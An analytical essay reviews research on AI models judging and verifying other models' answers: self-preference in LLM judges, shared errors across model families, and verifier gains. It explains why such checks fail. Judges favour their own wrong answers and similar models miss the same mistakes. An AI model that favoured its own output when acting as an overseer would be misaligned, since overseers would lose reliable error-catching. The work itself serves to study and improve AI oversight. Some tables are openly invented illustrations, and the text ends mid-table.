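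A harmful choice need not be a biased one. If a judge got a question wrong, it may not know enough to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies had counted this inability as self-preference. They control for it in five steps:

1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right.
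2. Have the judge compare its own answer with the reference answer, in both orders, and record the probability it gives to a vote for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer to the same question from another model, and have the judge compare that with the same reference answer.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. If several other models got the question wrong, use the average of their probabilities.
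5. Average the differences over all such questions and test whether the result is reliably above zero.

The second comparison contains no answer by the judge, so the judge can't favour its own. Subtracting this comparison's result from the first's gives the excess, which is the extra support a wrong answer receives when the judge wrote it. On open-ended tasks without an answer key, an answer counts as wrong if a panel of other models preferred the reference answer.

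The coat problem, whose right answer is 270 dollars, illustrates the method. Suppose the judge subtracted the discount from the cost price and got 300, and another model subtracted the percentages, added 25 percent to 80 dollars, and also got 300. The judge compares each of these solutions with a correct one. All the figures in this table are invented, and the other three questions represent any that the judge got wrong.

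| Question | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coats | 70% | 62% | +8 |
| Second question | 90% | 85% | +5 |
| Third question | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| Fourth question | 60% | 56% | +4 |
| Average | 65% | 62% | +3 |

This judge votes for its own wrong answers 65 percent of the time and for other models' wrong answers 62 percent of the time, so authorship could explain only the difference of three percentage points. Without the second figure as a control, the judge would seem to favour itself heavily.

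### What the control leaves

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to data from four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and of Chen, Wei and their colleagues. They report that evaluator uncertainty accounts on average for 89.6 percent of measured self-preference. The remaining self-preference is statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task.

The 89.6 percent matches a plain average of the reductions in 50 of the 54 combinations, excluding the four on news summaries. Some of those reductions are larger than 100 percent because the judge gave more support to other models' wrong answers than to its own. Counting these as 100 percent would lower the average to about 85 percent, so the conclusion hardly depends on them. But the reductions differ widely between judges, as the results on MATH500 show.

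| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answers | Excess (points) | Wrong answers tested | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% | −1.5 | 71 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 9.4 | 29 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7% | −2.8 | 28 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% | 12.4 | 24 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 | 0.0004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% | −5.1 | 144 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 | 1.00 |
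| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3% | −2.1 | 73 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8% | −1.6 | 106 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7% | 1.4 | 99 | 0.32 |

On MATH500, seven of the 11 judges show no excess, and only two show a significant one. One of the two is Qwen2.5-72B, the most striking case in the earlier study, so that finding partly holds. The model gave its own wrong answers 54 percent of the vote and other models' wrong answers 34 percent, a large gap but one based on only 20 wrong answers. Small samples also make it hard to rule out an excess in the other strong Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points, based on 29 wrong answers, just missed significance.

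More favouritism remained on MMLU, where seven of the 11 judges had a significant excess. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the excess rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess, at 23.3 points. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training may lead a model to prefer certain ways of arguing, and that this preference shows up even in multiple-choice answers.

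The favouritism disappeared on the news summaries that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave their own inferior summaries about half the vote, but they gave inferior summaries by other models 18 to 23 percentage points more. This result depends on GPT-5's judgements of quality, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

### Does size make a judge more biased or less?

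*Beyond the Surface* reports that larger models have less self-preference, the opposite of the trend that remains after the control. The two studies' results conflict even on the same open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval. Between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-14B, the DBG score fell from 41.7 points to 2.1, while the excess rose from −0.2 to 9.2.

Roytburg and colleagues give a formula that explains how this can happen. If *a* is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, *h* the share of its inferior answers that it chooses anyway, and *m* the share of its better answers that it rejects, then

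DBG score = (1 − *a*) × *h* − *a* × *m*.

A judge that chooses between two answers at random has *h* and *m* at 50 percent. If its own answer is the better one on only 8 percent of questions, its DBG score is 50 − 8 = 42 points, even though it doesn't favour its own answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B has almost exactly this score. It gave close to 50 percent of the vote both to its own inferior answers and to those of other models, so its high score reflects poor judgment and poor answers.

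The formula can also hide a bias. If a judge has the better answer on 60 percent of questions, keeps 30 percent of its inferior answers and rejects 20 percent of its better ones, the two kinds of error cancel out and its DBG score is zero. The score is useful for ranking models because it measures how far a judge distorts the overall comparison between two of them. For catching errors, *h* matters more, as does how much of it comes from the judge having written the answer.

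### Is the remainder favouritism?

The control removes the effect of shared misconceptions as well as uncertainty. If a judge consistently treats discounts as applying to the cost price, it will vote with confidence for any solution that makes this mistake, including another model's. The control attributes those votes to uncertainty. In 41 of 56 experiments, judges' votes were less decided on questions they had got wrong than on others, which suggests that uncertainty is part of the explanation. But the 89.6 percent is better understood as everything that would have happened whoever wrote the answer, including the effect of shared misconceptions.

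A judge's excess may come from agreeing with its own conclusion rather than from favouring its own text. If its wrong answer is 300 dollars and the other model's is 240, the judge may prefer the first because it calculates 300 again. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three sets with known answers, Qwen2.5-32B's excess stayed at about 12 points, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9. Agreement may therefore explain some of Qwen2.5-72B's excess, but apparently not all of it.

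The remaining excess could still come from familiar wording, without any self-recognition. Testing this would require matching substitutes by perplexity as well as by outcome, and this control matches them only by outcome. Excluding substitutes from the judge's own family barely changed the results, though one might expect those answers to read most like the judge's own.

The substitutes can also mislead in the other direction. Llama-3.2-3B gave other models' wrong answers on MMLU 12.6 points more support than its own. A small model is unlikely to be biased against its own answers, so the other models' wrong answers were probably more convincing. If so, more convincing substitutes may have hidden some real favouritism in other judges. Overall, judges and their substitutes had similar success rates, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out for an individual judge.

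### Reasoning after the control

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test but had the models reason before giving a verdict. The table shows the excess in points, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
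| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

They conclude that reasoning helps inconsistently and that self-preference tends to rise on MMLU. The uncontrolled rates did rise for four of the five judges there, but the excess fell for all five. Reasoning therefore seems to have reduced favouritism on MMLU without making the judges better at recognising a right answer. On MATH500, the excess with reasoning was significant for all three Qwen models, and for the two smaller ones it was much larger than without reasoning. The runs with reasoning include several times as many wrong answers, so the questions differ and the changes aren't purely an effect of reasoning.

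The two studies also disagree before any control is applied. With short reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate on MATH500 was 19.3 percent in the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, whereas Roytburg and colleagues measured a vote of 46.6 percent for its own wrong answers. One study counts verdicts and the other averages probabilities, and they may treat ties differently, but it isn't clear that these differences explain such a wide gap. The claim that reasoning eliminates harmful self-preference is therefore unsettled, at least for mathematics.

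Training a model to reason doesn't clearly remove self-preference either. *Beyond the Surface* compares three models derived from Qwen2.5-32B. Each model judges its own AlpacaEval answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B.

| Judge | Chooses itself | Panel chooses it | DBG score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no reasoning training | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
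| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |

The study concludes that reasoning-trained models also favour themselves and aren't necessarily less biased than ordinary ones. The second claim is fair, but the evidence for the first is weak. QwQ-32B's 0.6 points amount to about three answers out of 500. When compared with human annotators, the panel's overall preference was off by three points, which is larger than two of the three scores in the table. QwQ-32B also won so many comparisons that it had little room to overrate itself. DBG scores also don't separate favouritism from poor judgment.

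### The cost of not being able to tell

Some true self-preference probably remains, mainly in the larger Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.3-70B, and more on factual questions than in mathematics. The effect can be substantial. Qwen2.5-72B's rise from 34 to 54 percent on MATH500 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.3, close to the smallest effect that *Verification Mirage* reported for verifiers accepting their own wrong answers. However, all these judges are from 2024 or early 2025, and the trend with size within one model family doesn't show what current models do.

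Removing favouritism would only partly solve the problem of catching errors. Qwen2.5-72B would still give a wrong answer 34 percent of the vote when the correct one was shown alongside it. Qwen2.5-3B has no measurable favouritism on MATH500, yet it gives its own wrong answers 48 percent of the vote, so it is about as good as chance at checking its own errors. A verifier usually has an even harder task, because it sees a single solution without a correct one for comparison.

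Rewriting a solution in a neutral style may reduce a model's preference for familiar wording, but it can't supply a fact the model is missing. A second model that gets the same questions wrong for the same reasons can't supply that fact either.

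## How often different models make the same mistakes

A simple formula shows how far shared misconceptions limit a verifier. Let *s* be the share of the solver's errors that come from misconceptions the verifier also holds, and assume that the verifier accepts all of these. Let *m* be the share of the remaining errors that it misses. Then

share of errors missed = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*.

The table shows the fraction of the solver's errors that go undetected when 10 or 60 percent of them come from shared misconceptions. The two verifiers in the second row have the same misconceptions but miss other errors independently, and a solution has to pass both.

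| | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier, *m* = 0.2 | 28% | 68% |
| Two such verifiers | 14% | 62% |
| A verifier that misses nothing else, *m* = 0 | 10% | 60% |

When most errors are shared, checking more carefully or adding a second reviewer of the same kind helps little. But a low *s* is not enough if the verifier is weak. A verifier with *s* = 0.1 that misses 70 percent of the errors it doesn't share misses 73 percent in total, more than the capable verifier with *s* = 0.6.

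The formula is a simplification. A verifier's misconception may be weak enough that it still catches the error on some attempts, or the verifier may reach a contradiction and revise its answer. Researchers also rarely observe *s*. They usually give several models the same questions and count shared errors, in which two models give the same wrong answer.

### What counts as a high rate

How similar two models' mistakes look depends on the denominator. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 30 wrong. They are both wrong on 20, and on 12 of those they choose the same wrong option. They therefore make the same mistake on 12% of all the questions, but on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

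| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors among questions both get wrong | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| Shared errors among A's errors | 12 / 30 | 40% |
| Shared errors among questions at least one gets wrong | 12 / 40 | 30% |
| Agreement beyond chance on all questions | (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) | 0.42 |

The 40 percent figure is closest to *s*, because *s* is a share of all the solver's errors, including errors on questions the verifier would answer correctly.

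The last row is a simple case of CAPA, a similarity measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. CAPA corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

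If *a* and *b* are the two accuracies and each question has *k* options, the expected agreement of unrelated models is *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1). In the example, that is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The models agree on the 60 questions both get right and on the 12 shared errors, so their actual agreement is 0.72.

The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions don't count as opposites. An older measure, error consistency, treats any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways would count as identical.

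### Agreement among hundreds of models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models' answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If both chose at random |
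|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The rates are lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

In a regression, two models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. By the regression's coefficients, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often than two average models on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on Helm. Choosing a checker from another developer therefore removed only a small part of the overlap on Helm, where two average models from different developers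 still gave the same wrong answer to 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

Models from different developers may also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two models, but a rate that high suggests there is one.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their answers were, beyond what their accuracy would explain.

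### Why more accurate models might agree more

One possible reason is that developers increasingly train on the same data with the same methods, so their models have the same gaps. But selection could produce a similar trend, because the few questions that two strong models both fail may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong option. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explains their result and found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions. This is some evidence against selection, although a hard question doesn't necessarily have one tempting wrong answer.

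Flawed answer keys can also make stronger models seem more alike in their mistakes. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. Suppose two weak models both fail 50 questions, 5 of which have a wrong key. They choose the same option on all 5 of those and on a third of the other 45, so they agree on 20 of 50, or 40 percent. Two strong models fail the same 5 questions but only 15 with correct keys. If they also choose the same option on all 5 and on a third of the rest, they agree on 10 of 20, or 50 percent. Their rate is higher only because the flawed questions make up more of their supposed errors.

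*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so near-unanimous disagreement with a key is a good reason to check it. These cases are too rare to explain why models make the same mistakes in general. For every pair of models, there were at least 994 questions that both got wrong, and even the least similar pair chose the same wrong option significantly more often than chance.

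### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about second models. They studied self-consistent errors, which a model repeats each time it answers the same question. For each question, the model gave its most likely answer and then 15 more with some randomness. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge), and the models answered in their own words.

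On these questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors, which a model repeats when asked again, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Asking a larger model the same question again therefore reveals a smaller share of its errors. But Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

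This seems hard to reconcile with the 60 percent on Helm, but the two figures can both be true of the same models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Qwen repeats an error on 100 questions:

- Llama answers 60 of them correctly.
- On 24 of the other 40, it gives the same wrong answer as Qwen at the first attempt.
- On 10 of those 24, it gives that answer every time.

Kim and colleagues would count 24 out of 40, or 60 percent, and Tan and colleagues would count 10 out of 100. The question format also matters, because a multiple-choice question gives both models the same few wrong answers to choose from, whereas a free-form answer can be wrong in many more ways.

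The 10 percent is too optimistic for someone choosing a verifier, because Llama may also accept a wrong answer that it gives only some of the time. Llama-3.1-70B is also five times the size of Qwen2.5-14B, so part of the low overlap may come from its greater knowledge rather than its different family. The 9.6 percent applies only to this pair of models.

### Reading a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues used this low overlap to build an error detector, which they call a cross-model probe. It works in four steps:

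1. The solver answers a question, and a small classifier (the probe) estimates from the solver's activations whether the answer is wrong.
2. A second model reads the same question and answer.
3. Another probe makes the same estimate from the second model's activations.
4. A weighted average of the two estimates gives the final score.

Both probes learn from answers already marked right or wrong. The table gives the AUROC for telling self-consistent errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance. The second column covers semantic entropy, which samples several answers from the solver and treats disagreement among them as a sign of possible error.

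| Solver and questions | Semantic entropy | Solver's probe | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy fails on these questions because the solver gives the same answer every time. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors. Adding the second model helped in every case, but the table doesn't show whether its family or its ability was responsible. Tan and colleagues also varied the second model while keeping Qwen2.5-7B as the solver on SciQ. The solver's probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

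| Second model | About 3 billion parameters | About 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (same family) | 0.836 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3 (another family) | 0.845 | 0.879 |

Changing the family added one point at either size, and using the much larger model added more than three. These are small differences on one set of questions, but they suggest that ability mattered more than family here. The probe shows that the second model's activations contain information about the error, but the model might not report the error if asked to check the answer.

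### Newer models and other ways to measure difference

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, each with four options. Ding had each model answer each question many times and used its most common answer. Models tend to avoid option D whatever it contains, so two models could choose the same answer just because they favour the same letters. Ding therefore estimated how often models would match by chance by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which keeps the letter preferences but removes any link to the questions' content.

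| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The models usually repeated these shared answers across samples, so most of the answers didn't match by chance. The comparison uses only about a dozen questions per pair, and Ding calls it exploratory. All four models got the same six questions wrong. On at least one of these, they all chose D where the answer key lists B, so that key may also be wrong.

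Ding's larger study, in which 53 people ran GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, also shows that a model's agreement with itself can be weak evidence that its answer is right. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

If a developer's name is a poor guide to shared errors, the way models write may be a better one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. A compression program saves space by storing repeated patterns only once, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less space together than separately. If *C* is the compressed size, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

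distance = (*C*(*x* and *y* together) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*).

If each text compresses to 100 bytes and both together to 150, the distance is 0.5. Tieman and Markou then repeated the calculation on scrambled text to remove the part of the distance that came only from character frequencies.

One study measured how differently pairs of models write and compared this with how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks. Because some wrong options are tempting to many models, the study based the rate of shared errors expected by chance on how often the other 36 models agreed on each question. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks.

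The effect is consistent but weak, and it depends on the correction for character frequency. Without the correction, more distant pairs shared slightly more errors. Even the pairs that wrote most differently shared more errors than expected by chance. The study is observational, so it doesn't show that choosing a more distant model would make a checker better.

### Why a majority can lose to one model

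A majority vote also relies on models making different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, but the paper doesn't report how often this would happen by chance.

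The majority vote did better than 11 of the 15 models and about ten points better than the models' average of 74.6 percent, so it would help someone who doesn't know which model is best. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true compared with the best model. Fifteen models with the same average accuracy but independent errors would gain far more from voting, with a correct majority on about 98 percent of questions.

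At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 percent of the time. The figure is therefore almost no evidence that the models collectively know the answers, though Manrique and colleagues take it as a sign that they do.

Some of the shared failures came from the questions themselves. Some questions referred to a document the models didn't receive or to a court ruling issued after their training, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". Neither a different verifier nor a larger panel would have helped with the missing document.

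### Disagreement as a warning

If shared errors go unnoticed, disagreement between models should reveal the errors they don't share. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this on seven small models of up to 8 billion parameters. A second model reads the solver's answer and, without writing anything, assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). Cross-model perplexity is

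exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the second model gives to each token of the answer. If it gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.01, the perplexity is 100. High perplexity means that the second model would not have expected this answer.

The signal worked largely as expected from the argument about shared errors. Llama-3-8B's perplexity on OLMo-7B's answers to MMLU questions was about nine times as high when only OLMo would have been wrong as in the other cases, including those where both were wrong. The table compares several signals by AUROC, averaged over model pairs whose accuracies differ by more than five points.

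| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA without source text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the second model whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy of the solver's own answers | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Having the second model answer and comparing | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

On GSM8K, the only dataset here that needs several steps of reasoning, having the second model solve the problem worked far better than measuring the probability it assigned to the solver's text. Solving the problem takes more compute, because the second model has to write out a solution.

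Gorbett and Jana argue that on MMLU the signal works because the two models are trained differently, since the difference in their accuracy hardly mattered (correlation 0.12). The best pair in their selected MMLU results comes from two model families, with Qwen2.5-7B reading OLMo-7B's answers (AUROC 0.90). But Llama-1B's answers allow a more direct comparison, because both a larger Llama and a Qwen model read them.

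| Reader of Llama-1B's answers | MMLU | TriviaQA without source text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (same family) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (another family) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The reader from the same family as the solver did at least as well as the reader from a different family every time, even on GSM8K, where Qwen's own accuracy was 90 percent and Llama's was 61 percent. The reader didn't need to come from a different family to provide the signal, at least when it was much larger than the solver.

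The signal failed when Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA with source text. Its AUROC was 0.42, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to gaps that the two models share. However, the perplexity Mistral assigned to its own answers had an even lower AUROC, 0.30, and that measure doesn't involve Qwen. The wording of the answers may have distorted both measures.

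### Answering wrongly and accepting a wrong answer

Researchers count shared errors by having models answer questions separately, but a verifier is given a solution to check. It might catch a mistake that it would have made itself, or accept one that it would not have made. Kim and colleagues simulated a judge by marking an answer correct whenever it matched the judge's own. Their judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same developer. But the simulation assumes that a model accepts exactly the answers it would give, so it can't test that assumption.

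The GSM8K figures from Gorbett and Jana suggest that a model often fails to catch errors it wouldn't make itself. Comparing the second model's own answer with the solver's gave an AUROC of 0.90, but asking it directly whether the solver's answer was correct gave only 0.60. The second models evidently had information they didn't use in their verdicts. These were small models that had to answer at once. For such models, a low rate of shared errors would greatly overstate how many errors they catch, but a verifier that can reason first would probably do better.

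Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions were correct, without showing the judges the right answers. Judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent versus 41 percent).

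If the models were equally accurate in free text, the judge must have accepted at least half of the small Qwen model's wrong answers and at least a third of Llama's. The actual rates would be higher if the judge also rejected some correct answers, but the overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether it did.

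## Pairing every solver with every verifier

Lu and colleagues tested the choice of verifier directly, rather than inferring it from counts of shared errors. They had 37 open-weight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve the same problems. Each model then judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families, always with the same prompt.

The main comparison uses 21 models from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, which their developers had trained to follow instructions or to reason. The other 16 are base models, which have gone through pre-training only. Lu and colleagues count a base model and its further-trained version as different families, because the two often behave very differently. The problems came from nine sets:

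- **Mathematics:** GSM8K, and 963 problems from AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers.
- **Puzzles and calculation:** 1,000 each of small satisfiability problems (3SAT), Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, and multiplications of 4 × 4 matrices.
- **Knowledge:** CommonSenseQA, GPQA, and the science and social science parts of MMLU.

Each verifier explained its judgment and then labeled the solution correct or incorrect. Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's results separately for its own solutions, those from other models in its family, and those from models in all other families.

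### What verifier gain predicts

Verifier gain is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver gets 600 of 1,000 problems right and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct solutions, the gain depends on how many wrong solutions the verifier also accepts.

| | False acceptance rate 40% | False acceptance rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (of 600) | 540 | 540 |
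| Wrong solutions accepted (of 400) | 160 | 80 |
| Precision | 77.1% | 87.1% |
| Verifier gain | 17.1 points | 27.1 points |

Lu and colleagues use the gain to predict the result of rejection sampling, in which the solver retries each problem until the verifier accepts a solution. But the formula pools all problems, so it is exact only if the solver has the same chance of success on each of them. Suppose the solver always gets 600 problems right and always gets the other 400 wrong. One round of checking gives the same results as before, and the formula still predicts 87.1 percent. But resampling now gains nothing, because every new attempt at the 400 problems is also wrong, and the verifier eventually accepts one. The user gets the full 27.1-point gain only by leaving the rejected problems unanswered.

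Lu and colleagues also tested the formula's predictions by running actual rejection sampling with every pairing of 12 models, the three smallest from each of the four families. The solver had up to nine attempts per problem, and if the verifier accepted none, the last attempt counted. The results followed the predicted trends, with some noise where the predicted gains were small, and self-verification again produced the smallest gains. They call the formula a reliable predictor. It is reliable for ranking the settings, but it probably overstates the gain for solvers that repeat their errors.

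### Other families bring the largest gains

Models that solved more problems gave more accurate verdicts overall. But they accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. Gains from verification were smallest when models checked themselves, a little larger within a family, and largest across families. Better solvers gained no more from checking themselves than worse ones did. Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models improved somewhat, while the stronger Qwen3 and DeepSeek models hardly improved.

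Lu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models gain little because they may already check their work, unprompted, while solving. A model that has already reconsidered a step and kept it may well keep it again. Lu and colleagues also suggest that training has narrowed the range of answers these models give, so resampling provides fewer alternatives to choose from.

Both explanations are plausible, but Lu and colleagues offer them only as hypotheses. One could test the first by switching off a Qwen3 solver's reasoning mode, so that it checks its work less while solving, and seeing whether the gain from a separate check returns.

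Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with their trained versions to see how further training affects verification. Training improved solving accuracy by 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 percent for Qwen3. The trained models gained less from self-verification because they accepted more of their own wrong solutions, but they gained more from checking solutions from other model families. This increase was especially large for Qwen3.

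The cross-family half of this result is easier to interpret. When a trained verifier replaces its base version, the solvers from other families stay almost the same, so a larger gain means a better verifier. In self-verification, the solver changes too. Qwen3 makes far fewer errors after training, which leaves less to gain, and the remaining errors are different. The abstract attributes the effect to reasoning training in particular, which is doubtful because the trained Qwen2.5 models are not reasoning models. Another version of the abstract, under the title *Beyond Solving*, attributes it to post-training in general, which is what the experiment varied.

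### Similar solutions, lenient verdicts

Family is a crude measure of difference, so Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were. They turned each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity between two models' solutions over all problems. The 12 small models gave 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. In both groups, verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more similar. The gain clearly fell as similarity rose across families, but gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

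Accuracy could produce some of this trend. Two models that solve a problem correctly usually write similar solutions, so accurate models tend to look similar. An accurate solver also leaves less room for improvement. The 132 pairs come from only 12 models, so they are much weaker evidence than 132 independent observations. Goel and colleagues' similarity measure corrects for accuracy, and their judges still accepted more answers from similar models. I therefore think the link is probably real, though its size is harder to judge.

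### Some tasks are easier to check

In all three settings, verification helped more on GSM8K, AIME, 3SAT and Sudoku than on the knowledge questions and matrix multiplication. As with the satisfiability problems in Stav and colleagues' trials, a completed Sudoku is easy to check, because the verifier only has to look for repeated digits. But to check an answer to a chemistry question, the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

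Lu and colleagues explain the advantage of Sudoku and 3SAT by the theory of computation, in which such problems can take exponential time to solve but little time to check. This explanation is an odd fit for problems this small, since a 3SAT problem with at most eight variables has no more than 256 possible answers. A simpler explanation is that checking takes fewer steps, so a model has fewer chances to make a mistake. Lu and colleagues see no clear shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, although it is possible to multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results. This saves little work on 4 × 4 matrices.

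### Good verifiers and poor solvers

The ordering of the gains doesn't yet show that differences between the models cause them. When a strong model verifies its own answers, there is little to gain because it has few errors to correct. A weak model makes many errors but can't find them when it checks its own work. A strong verifier is paired with a weak solver only when the models check each other.

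An invented example with two models shows how much this matters. The strong model solves 90 percent of problems, and as a verifier it accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 20 percent of wrong ones. The weak model solves 40 percent of problems, and as a verifier it accepts 80 percent of correct solutions and 60 percent of wrong ones. These acceptance rates are the same whether a model checks its own solutions or the other model's.

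| Verifier | Solver | Solver's accuracy | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong (itself) | 90% | 97.6% | 7.6 |
| Weak | Weak (itself) | 40% | 47.1% | 7.1 |
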